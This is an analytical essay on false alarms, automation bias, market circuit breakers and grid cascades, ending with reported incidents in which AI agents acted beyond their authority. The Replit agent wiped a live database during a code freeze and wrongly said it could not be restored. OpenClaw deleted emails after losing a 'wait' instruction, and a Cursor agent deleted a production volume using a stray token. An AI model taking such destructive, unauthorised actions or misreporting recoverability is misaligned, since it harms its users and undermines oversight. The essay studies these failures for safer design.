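The director knew by 8:09 that the alert was false, but the agency took another 36 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from sending the alert again, but did not remove the message from anyone's screen or send an all-clear. The agency could cancel an alert but had prepared no way to correct one already sent. A missile from North Korea would have taken roughly 20 minutes to arrive, so anyone who relied on the alert system learned the truth well after it would have hit.

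Most of the delay came from having no procedure for a false alert, although staff had spent months refining the checklist for the drill. Twenty minutes went by before they met to discuss a correction, and preparing and sending it took another 14. Benton's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, a summary of the FCC's final report, gives 13 minutes as the time to the first authoritative public denial, which was visible only on social media. In the agency's own first timeline, included in the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018), officials received the alert on their phones at 8:10, slightly later than in the FCC's version.

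The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The wording was the same for tests and real alerts, and the prompt did not show the message text again. It could have caught an accidental click, but the officer reported believing that the attack was real, and someone who believed that would click "yes". The FCC could not check this account because the officer refused an interview.

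The other warning officers in the room had heard the word "exercise" and knew that it was a drill, so requiring a second officer's approval would probably have stopped the alert. The FCC's final report noted that the agency had no such requirement (Star-Advertiser, *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*). Afterwards the agency wrote a template for corrections and required two officers to validate every alert and test. If that rule also covers corrections, issuing one now takes two people when one should be enough.

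### Consent before action or a veto during a countdown

A designer can ask for a person's approval in two ways. With consent, the system acts only if the person says yes. With a veto, it starts a countdown and acts unless the person says no. Suppose the person responds in time 80% of the time. Assume also that, when they respond, they reject 90% of false alarms and approve 95% of real ones.

| Design | Chance of acting on a false alarm | Chance of failing to act in a real emergency |
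|---|---|---|
| Consent | 8% | 24% |
| Veto | 28% | 4% |

In both columns the designs differ by 20 percentage points, which is the chance that nobody responds. The choice between consent and a veto therefore depends on what should happen when nobody responds, which can be decided with the threshold formula. If the alarm alone makes the condition likely enough to justify acting, the action should go ahead unless someone vetoes it. Otherwise it should require consent, as a nuclear launch clearly should.

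This calculation assumes that people judge equally well under both designs, which is doubtful. A countdown puts them under pressure, and a veto makes monitoring their main task. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people to do the monitoring, which is the job they do worst.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for people. Roughly, those in the loop approve each case, those on the loop watch the system and step in when needed, and those over the loop supervise it as a whole. Supervision over the loop can handle large numbers of cases but reveals harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining all three and reserving individual approval for cases that involve high stakes or vulnerable people.

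Having a person approve every case soon becomes impractical as the number of cases grows. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, with help from Maven, an AI-enabled command system. At five minutes per target, one person would have needed 83 hours to review them all. One target was a school in Minab, probably hit because of outdated data. More than 150 people died there, mostly children.

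### What the approver can check

Bayes' rule shows how strongly an approval indicates that an alarm is real. If a person approves 95% of real alarms and 10% of false ones, an approval multiplies the odds that the alarm is real by 9.5. If the person approves 95% of both, an approval leaves the odds unchanged, and the approval step adds only a delay and a person who can be blamed for the outcome. This is likely when the approver sees only the system's own conclusion.

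The crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries were in nearly the same position in 2003. In March, a battery in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado after its computer classified the plane as an anti-radar missile. In April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile. The two mistakes killed three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in an organisation that usually favoured the automated settings.

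Britain's Ministry of Defence investigation into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and that they were still waiting for communications equipment that would have shown them a wider picture of the air traffic. The investigators also thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew made the decision to fire using evidence that came almost entirely from the Patriot system.

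In 2026 a chain of approvals failed in much the same way. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that a report from that spring had described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* retells what CNN's sources said about the report's origin. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined classified and public material and invented the conclusion. The analyst didn't notice, used AI again to put the report into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command.

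Commanders treated the chatbot-linked report about a ship's cargo like any other. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one source as saying the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". All four of CNN's sources are anonymous, and US Central Command did not immediately comment. Days later, three senior senators demanded investigations into this kind of failure, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

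Every commander who approved the operation relied on the same report, so their agreement added little evidence. The standard format made this worse by hiding where the claim came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

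Staging helped here. Launching aircraft and preparing boarding teams took time, so somebody could still check the report, and turning back did little harm. But no rule seems to have required the check. Keating notes that it is unclear how the error was found, and CNN's sources said that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets.

### Experiments on automation bias

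Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The alarms in 1983 encouraged Petrov to believe the missile warning. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a siren and a large red screen flashing "launch" and "missile strike".

One experiment put 113 people in a similar position. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, and had 105 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but some participants also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, that put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

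| What the participants had seen | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI advice that had been badly wrong once before | 9.1% |

The percentages represent 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so the main result depends on about eight extra launches. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human expert, which might have been just as persuasive. Even so, it is striking that one earlier failure made people check the indicators for themselves again.

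That fits a finding by Lyell and Coiera, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes from a review of earlier research. People make more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies, so improving the machine can weaken the human check on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training approvers on cases in which the machine is wrong, though the Hawaii drill shows why this training should be kept away from the live system.

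Kahn and colleagues also compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Participants rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

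Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI explain the cadets' better judgement. That may be part of the reason, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice round they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, hardly better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. In an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

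If approving an action takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, the designer of the approval screen should expect too many approvals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

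Approvers can also record their own decision before they see the machine's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced over-reliance, although participants preferred and trusted the designs that did not require it. For an irreversible action, reducing over-reliance seems more important than the approvers' comfort.

### Errors that people catch and machines share

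Despite this record, a person can be a valuable check because people tend to fail in different ways from sensors and software. Petrov wondered why anyone would start a war with only five missiles, which the satellite system was not built to assess. The other officers in Hawaii understood the word "exercise". Officials eventually checked the basis for the report about the Chinese ship.

In the earlier example, a fault shared by all the additional sensors kept the probability of a real attack from rising above about 9%, however many of them agreed. Approval from a person who approves 95% of real alarms and only 10% of false ones, including those the shared fault causes, would raise it to about 49%, which is still far short of the 99% that a launch would need.

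People also overrule machines that are right. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) expect AI to make such decisions harder by speeding up a crisis and flooding leaders with information.

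Having a second AI model review the first one's advice may not avoid human weaknesses. The experiment modelled on Petrov's position also tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten runs in each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched in any run without the false assessment, but with it GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. Newer models may well do better, but a model that reads the first one's conclusion along with the evidence is not an independent check. The reviewer, whether a person or a machine, should assess the raw evidence before seeing the recommendation.

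## When the automatic response worsens the condition

Some automatic responses change what their sensors measure. A rule that stops trading when share prices fall can give people a reason to sell, and a power plant that disconnects because the voltage is too high can raise it further for the plants still connected. By contrast, a smoke detector does not make a room smokier, so its designer can treat smoke as something outside the system.

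This feedback can arise because people know the rule and act before it triggers, or because one trip pushes other machines past their own thresholds. A false trip can then create the condition that was missing, which the sensors will correctly detect.

Suppose each trip causes *g* further trips on average, each of those causes *g* more, and so on. If *g* is below 1, one initial trip leads on average to a total of

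1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

trips. That is 2 trips if *g* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the chain can continue until nothing is left to trip. A system can therefore seem safe for years while *g* rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and then fail badly after another small rise.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

Between June and August 2015, the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, fell by 45%. The Chinese regulator responded with a circuit breaker for the whole market, which took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5% either way from its previous close, all trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market would close for the day.

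The first trading day was 4 January. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues report when the index crossed each threshold.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Total trading time, out of a normal 240 minutes | About 138 minutes | About 13 minutes |

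The regulator suspended the circuit breaker late on 7 January. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, the regulator said that the mechanism had not had the expected effect and had amplified the market's swings. By then, share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of the previous year.

Prices might have fallen a long way without the rule. A weak survey of Chinese manufacturing appeared on 4 January, and the central bank lowered the yuan's reference rate on 7 January, though Jian and colleagues write that no major economic news came out in those four days. A ban on share sales by large shareholders was also due to expire on 8 January.

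### The rush before a halt

Economists call the suspected feedback the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the threshold. In 1994 Avanidhar Subrahmanyam explained why it might happen. Someone who needs to sell would normally spread the sales over time, but if a halt looks likely, selling everything now is safer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result with a model in which investors dislike holding shares they cannot sell when news arrives. Buyers then want a lower price, and each fall brings the halt closer.

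The speed of the second fall on 4 January shows that the market was in turmoil, but not that the circuit breaker caused the turmoil. In Jian and colleagues' data, one-minute changes in the price of CSI 300 futures had a standard deviation of about 0.18% while the rule was in force. If a price moves at random, the chance that it falls by *d* at some point in the next *t* minutes is twice the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *d* / (σ√*t*), where σ is the one-minute standard deviation. For a fall of 2 percentage points within seven minutes, that is about 1 in 30,000. But if prices were moving three times as much as usual just then, which is plausible in a panic, the chance rises to about 1 in 6.

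Jian and colleagues looked for a change in behaviour as the index approached the 5% threshold. They compared 2,700 minutes of futures trading just before the circuit-breaker rule began with 624 minutes under it. Closeness to the threshold made sudden price jumps more likely, but it did not make a price fall more likely or increase ordinary volatility. They found no such link with jumps in a control period, when a similar fall happened without a circuit breaker. Trading volume rose from 52 to 81 contracts a minute, while the number of contracts on offer at the best prices hardly changed, which fits a rush to trade.

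The result depends on only 10 jumps, which Jian and colleagues found in the 624 minutes. About 480 of those minutes came from 5 and 6 January, when the circuit breaker did not operate. They also left out all trading after the first halt each day, so their study does not cover the rapid move from 5% to 7%.

Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, did cover the second threshold. They ran more than 150,000 regressions on over 30 million observations from individual shares, controlling for the tendency of falling prices to keep falling. Prices tended to fall further as the market neared either limit. The effect was stronger near the 7% limit, as the theory predicts, since a trader has more reason to fear a closed market than a 15-minute pause. However, all the observations concern the same four halts on two days, so they are much weaker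 evidence than 30 million independent observations would be.

Li (2019), in *Do circuit breakers impede trading behavior?*, found no magnet effect in the index's minute-by-minute values from 2015. A move past 5% did not make a further move towards 7% more likely to any statistically significant degree. But China had no market-wide circuit breaker that year, so the result is a useful baseline for the market without the rule and cannot show how traders react to it.

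Li also argues that the thresholds were not too easy to reach, because the index was beyond them for only 1,767 of the year's roughly 60,000 trading minutes. That 3% seems a lot for an emergency measure. Vereckey notes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the American market-wide circuit breaker operated only once between 1988 and the start of 2020.

Evidence from other countries is mixed too. Chen and colleagues studied American index futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility, trading volume and the risk of sharp falls all rose as the market neared its threshold. But Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, examined nine halts in six countries in March 2020 and found that trading became lighter and steadier before most of them.

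The main difficulty is that a market 1 point from a 7% threshold has already fallen 6%, and large falls frighten people whether or not a halt is near. To separate the effect of the approaching halt from the effect of the fall itself, a study needs to compare falls of the same size under different thresholds. The United States has changed its thresholds several times, so researchers could make this comparison, although such falls are rare.

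In a laboratory, researchers can choose the rules for each market. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* describes nine artificial markets, some with a trading halt, some with a full closure and some with neither. The prospect of a closure made participants trade earlier, but prices strayed no further from the shares' true value. These results make a rush to trade in China fairly believable, but they do not show how much of the fall there it caused.

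A circuit breaker may still be worth having, because in Chen and colleagues' model it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation. Hu and Ming (2025), in *When Do Circuit Breakers Stabilize Markets?*, conclude from another model that halts calm the market after mild shocks but amplify severe ones, which are the emergencies regulators want halts for.

### Halts that spread on 24 August 2015

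In the United States, the trading problems on 24 August 2015 arose mostly because halts in one security affected others. Share prices opened sharply lower after falls in Asia, and the Limit Up-Limit Down rules, which pause trading in single securities, triggered 1,278 halts. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes an SEC official as saying that more than 80% of the halts involved exchange-traded products.

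Most of these are funds that hold a basket of shares and have their own shares traded on an exchange. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do that, they need reliable prices for the shares in the basket.

That morning many of those prices were missing. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35, five minutes after the official start, it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to an SEC staff study summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Traders who could not value a fund's basket had good reason to stay away. With few buyers, sell orders drove the fund's price to the edge of its permitted band, and trading in the fund stopped. Options on the fund then stopped trading too.

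Halts often led to more halts. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, of which 90 had at least one halt, 50 had more than four and one had eleven. (The memo's cover note describes the 90 as the funds with no halts, but the detailed figures show the reverse.)

The same analysis compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Two had no halts, and the gap between their buying and selling prices was about six times its usual width. The third had two halts, and between the halts its gap grew to more than 250 times its average. Since all three funds hold nearly the same shares, the value of their holdings can't explain the difference. The halts may have driven buyers away, although the third fund must already have been in trouble to trigger its first halt.

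Late openings are only part of the explanation, because InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* points out that a large fund of Nasdaq shares was also very volatile, and Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that halts in funds followed from a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of buyers and sellers. Traders can withdraw out of fear as well as because prices are missing.

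The delays, themselves a safeguard, also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from operating, because they left the index it depends on, the S&P 500, out of date. The index used Friday's closing price for every share that had not yet opened, so the published figure fell by only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold. The largest fund tracking the index fell by 7.8%, and the fund's underlying value, estimated from recent trades, fell by 8%.

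### What regulators changed about reopening

Exchanges had agreed on how to stop trading in a security but not on how to restart it. Some returned waiting orders to brokers and others kept them. One exchange limited how far the reopening price could be from the last price. When buyers and sellers could only be matched at a price outside that range, sell orders stayed unfilled and pushed the price down again. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the American fund industry's trade body, ICI, reports that some securities were halted again within a minute of reopening.

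The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) sets out the new rules. Previously, if a security's main exchange had not reopened it after ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it. Now they must wait for the main exchange to set a price, however long that takes, and nobody may trade until new price bands are in place around that price.

As an exception, if the main exchange has a technical fault, the others may resume trading after at least ten minutes. The price that caused the halt becomes the new reference price, and the bands are three times their normal width for the first 30 seconds. Suppose a share with a reference price of $20 and a 5% band stopped trading at $19. It could restart at any price from $16.15 to $21.85. Under the old band, any price below $19 would have risked another halt. Separate changes to exchange rules let the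 range of permitted reopening prices widen until buyers and sellers agree on a price.

### Three units sharing a load

Machines can produce the same kind of cascade even when nobody anticipates anything. Suppose three transformers share a load of 240 megawatts (MW) equally, so each carries 80 MW. A relay disconnects any transformer that carries more than 110 MW for ten seconds. One relay malfunctions and disconnects its transformer. The other two now carry 120 MW each, and ten seconds later their relays disconnect them too. Everyone loses power because of one false trip, even though the other two relays worked as designed.

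A group of *n* units can survive the loss of one only if the others can carry the whole load. If each can carry 100 MW indefinitely, three units can safely share 200 MW, or 67% of their combined capacity. In general the safe fraction is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so ten units could run at 90%.

If each relay has a 1% chance of a false trip in a year, the group carrying 240 MW has about a 3% chance of a total blackout each year, or one in 34 years. At 200 MW, a blackout takes a second false trip before anyone has repaired the first. If repairs take a day, the chance is

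0.03 × 2 × 0.01 / 365,

or about 1.6 in a million a year. Adding a fifth to the load makes a blackout roughly 18,000 times more likely. Real equipment would not do as well as the second figure, since relays of the same type can share a fault, but the first figure needs no shared fault at all.

### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

On 14 August 2003, a cascade cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and 61,800 MW of load. The two governments set up a joint inquiry, which produced the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The main events were these:

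1. At about 2:14 p.m., alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The operators did not realise it.
2. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees, and relays correctly disconnected them. Their load moved to other lines.
3. Just before 4:06, a relay disconnected a fourth major line, from Sammis to Star, which was overloaded but had no fault.
4. Over the next seven minutes or so, lines and power plants disconnected one after another across the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

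The relay on the fourth line was a backup meant to detect distant short circuits. Such relays divide the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result suggests a fault. In an invented example, a line at 200,000 volts carrying 1,000 amperes gives 200 ohms. If the current rises to 2,500 amperes and the voltage sags to 180,000, the result is 72 ohms, and a relay set to act below 80 will disconnect the line. The overload produced the proxy signal, although the trigger condition, a short circuit, was absent. Every line lost this way increased the current on the others and lowered their voltage, which brought their relays closer to wrongly disconnecting them too.

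*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the reliability organisation NERC, holds people and organisations responsible and says that blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose". If the trees had been trimmed or the alarms had worked, the blackout would probably not have happened that day. But the relays spread a problem in Ohio to eight states and a Canadian province, and some line will always fail eventually. American rules now require such relays to tolerate loads well above a line's emergency rating, even at reduced voltage, which gives operators time to act.

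The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 started with the opposite condition, too much voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the European grid operators' summary of the final report from March 2026, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and power plants that disconnected. It describes the event as the first of its kind.

The feedback worked through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the local voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. When a plant that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises. The lines that carried its output now carry less power, and lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage further. More plants then disconnect to protect their equipment.

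According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the first plants disconnected at 12:32 and the whole cascade took about 90 seconds. At 12:33:19 the Iberian grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the last links to France tripped at 12:33:23. Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its load and Portugal all 5,900 MW.

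The grid's automatic defence plans operated but could not stop the collapse. The standard response to a shortage of generation is to disconnect some customers. This restores the balance between supply and demand, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. If the voltage is already too high, disconnecting customers can make it worse.

Small solar installations may have added to the problem. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, a reposted news article, says that many of their inverters, which connect the panels to the grid, tripped because of high voltage. These inverters are sensitive to high voltage even when the voltage on the main lines is within limits.

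Disconnecting was still reasonable for each plant, since high voltage can destroy equipment. The disconnections are probably one reason Spain had its power back within 16 hours and Portugal within 12. The problem was the combination of the plants' settings, which no single plant's owner could see or correct.

### Alerts that alarm the other side

Two nuclear powers that watch each other form a similar loop. If one puts its bombers on alert because of a false warning, the other may detect the preparations and raise its own alert, which the first then takes as confirmation of the warning. By this stage the evidence is real, because the second side's forces are getting ready. Checking satellites against radars offers no protection, since both are measuring a reaction to the original mistake.

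If each side's response is on average half as strong as the move that provoked it, the formula with *g* = 0.5 gives a total response from the two sides of twice the first move. If fear during a crisis raises *g* to 0.9, the total is ten times the first move. None of the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 is known to have caused a Soviet alert, which suggests that *g* was low at the time, but it could be higher in a week when both sides expect war. Governments can keep *g* lower by taking steps that the other side cannot see or that clearly don't threaten it, and by using a direct line to explain what their forces are doing.

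### Designing against feedback

Thresholds should be far enough apart for the first response to take effect. China left only 2 percentage points between the fall that paused trading and the fall that closed the market, while the American thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%. When trading resumed on 4 January, 93 minutes remained before the close. If prices had moved randomly by 0.18% a minute, with no magnet effect, the market would have had about a 1 in 4 chance of falling another 2 points in that time. With a 6-point gap, like the one between the first two American thresholds, the chance would have been about 1 in 1,600. Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, told Vereckey that volatile markets such as China's need wider limits than the American ones.

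Chen also advises regulators to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on the price level. American markets halted trading four times in ten days in March 2020, although Chen sees no obvious sign that the market was failing. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when volatility, not the price, passes a limit, and shows in a model that this weakens the magnet effect.

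Delays should let the mildest remedy act first. In the transformer example, a device that disconnects 40 MW of customers after two seconds would leave the two remaining transformers carrying 100 MW each, well before their ten-second relays act. One customer in six would lose power instead of all of them. Staggering the relays without disconnecting any customers would not help, because the third transformer would have to carry all 240 MW once the second tripped. The first response has to push the condition back towards normal. For high voltage, equipment that absorbs reactive power should switch on before any plant disconnects.

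Restarting also needs a common plan. After a long power cut, heaters and refrigerators all start together and draw more power than usual, so operators reconnect a few districts at a time and wait for the load to settle. Similarly, the American reopening rules make every exchange wait for one agreed price.

The designer has to test the whole system, including the people in it. According to Li, the Chinese exchanges used data from 2015 to design and test their circuit breaker. Replaying old prices shows how often a rule would have been triggered, but the traders in that data could not react to a rule they did not know about. A trial with real participants, or at least simulated ones who know the rule, can reveal a rush that a replay would miss.

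Engineers can simulate a power grid using the actual settings of every protective device, including small solar inverters. In the simulation, they can falsely trip each device in turn at the highest load they expect and count how many others trip as a direct result. The average count is an estimate of *g*.

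## How AI agents misread a situation and act on it

An AI agent chooses which signs of a problem to act on. If someone asks it to repair a broken database, it reads whatever text, files and tool outputs it comes across, treats some of them as signs of what is wrong, and acts on them, sometimes within seconds. It may rely on different signs next time, so nobody can measure in advance how often they will mislead it. Engineers can simulate a power grid relay because its setting is fixed, but an agent has no such setting.

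In this section, "the agent believes" is shorthand for what the agent's text and actions suggest. Its text and actions don't always agree, which makes some of the cases below hard to interpret.

### Wrong, stale and unauthorized

Suppose a company tells an agent to delete servers that nobody uses. The agent can make three different errors:

1. Its belief is wrong. It sees no logins for a month and concludes that a server is idle, but the server runs the payroll without anyone logging in.
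2. Its belief is stale. The server was idle when the agent listed it on Monday, a colleague started using it on Tuesday, and the agent deletes it on Wednesday.
3. Its belief is right, but it has no authority to act. The server is idle, but it belongs to another department, which is keeping it for an audit.

The agent could discover the payroll job from traffic records, and the colleague by checking again just before the deletion. It could not learn about the audit by inspecting the server, so it would have to ask the owner.

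The longer an agent waits to act after checking a condition, the more likely it is that the condition has changed. Suppose an agent deletes idle servers, and people put each idle server back into use at random, about once every 30 days. If the agent acts ten minutes after checking, the chance that a given server is back in use is about 1 in 4,300. After two days the chance is about 6%, so an agent working through a two-day-old list of 50 servers would delete about three that people were using.

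### Replit and the empty database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. But it still wiped a live database with records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

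An AI coding agent saw database queries come back empty. In messages quoted in 80 Level's *AI coding tool deletes months of work for developer*, it wrote that it had "panicked" and run a command that updates a database's structure to match the app's code. It had thought the command was safe because another program reported "No changes detected".

This explanation is not very convincing. If the database was already empty, there was nothing left to delete, and if its structure needed no changes, the command should have done nothing. The queries may have been faulty, or an earlier step may have removed the records.

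An empty result can mean that the data is gone, the query is wrong, or the program is connected to a different database. Counting the records through a separate connection would have helped the agent tell these apart. The agent should also have checked which database it was about to change, since Lemkin had not realised that the test and live versions of the app shared one. But these checks were secondary, because under the freeze the agent had no authority to run the command, whatever it believed about the data.

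The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The data was recovered, but reports differ on who recovered it. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both accounts would fit if Lemkin used Replit's feature, as he may have.

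Replit has since given every app separate development and production databases, and Replit's *Production databases* says that the agent cannot modify the production one. The agent can still affect it indirectly, because changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, carry over to the production database when a user publishes the app.

### OpenClaw and the forgotten instruction

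In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried the open-source agent OpenClaw on her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her main inbox was much larger and filled the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. The software then replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction, which dropped her instruction to wait.

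The agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot, which shows a command labelled "Nuclear option" that would move every email older than 15 February to the trash, except those on a list to keep. Yue could not stop the agent by sending messages from her phone and had to run to the computer. TechBriefly puts the loss at about 200 emails, while Gizmodo reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, which doesn't fit well with a command that excluded the emails on a list. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so she could probably have restored many of them.

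The agent could have made these deletions even if it understood the inbox correctly, because it had lost the rule about what it was allowed to do. If it had checked for Yue's approval before the first deletion, it would have found none. Her instruction was a prohibition held in the agent's memory, and this was fail-deadly because losing the instruction removed the restraint. An agent that may delete only items on an approved list fails safe, because without the list it isn't allowed to delete anything.

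Compaction does not explain why the agent kept going after Yue sent new messages. The agent may have been partway through a series of commands and set to read her messages only after finishing them. Her weeks of testing were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the test inbox was apparently never large enough to trigger compaction.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a practice copy of the system, when it found mismatched login credentials. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. It used a token, a key that lets programs give commands, that it had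 found in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. It would have found the error by looking up what was connected to the volume. The agent also lacked authority, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. One of its rules banned destructive commands unless the user requested them, but the wording covered only git, a tool for managing versions of code. This deletion went through Railway's programming interface. Most people would see that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to a live database, but the wording left the agent to infer that.

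Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Three days after the deletion, Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Crane and Railway disagree on two details. Crane wrote that the backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that the company held further copies off-site. Crane also wrote that every Railway token could do anything, whereas Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and says that this token had the widest access. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* partly supports both claims about tokens, since narrower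 ones did exist, but even the narrowest could delete a live volume.

Anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. The same deletion by a program took effect immediately, and Railway extended the 48-hour window to programs only after Crane's loss. Eleven days before that loss, another customer reported in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026) that they had used the same command on the wrong one of two volumes, apparently without an agent. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. So people can make this mistake too, and Railway already knew that the command could not be undone.

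### A live database in the place of a disposable one

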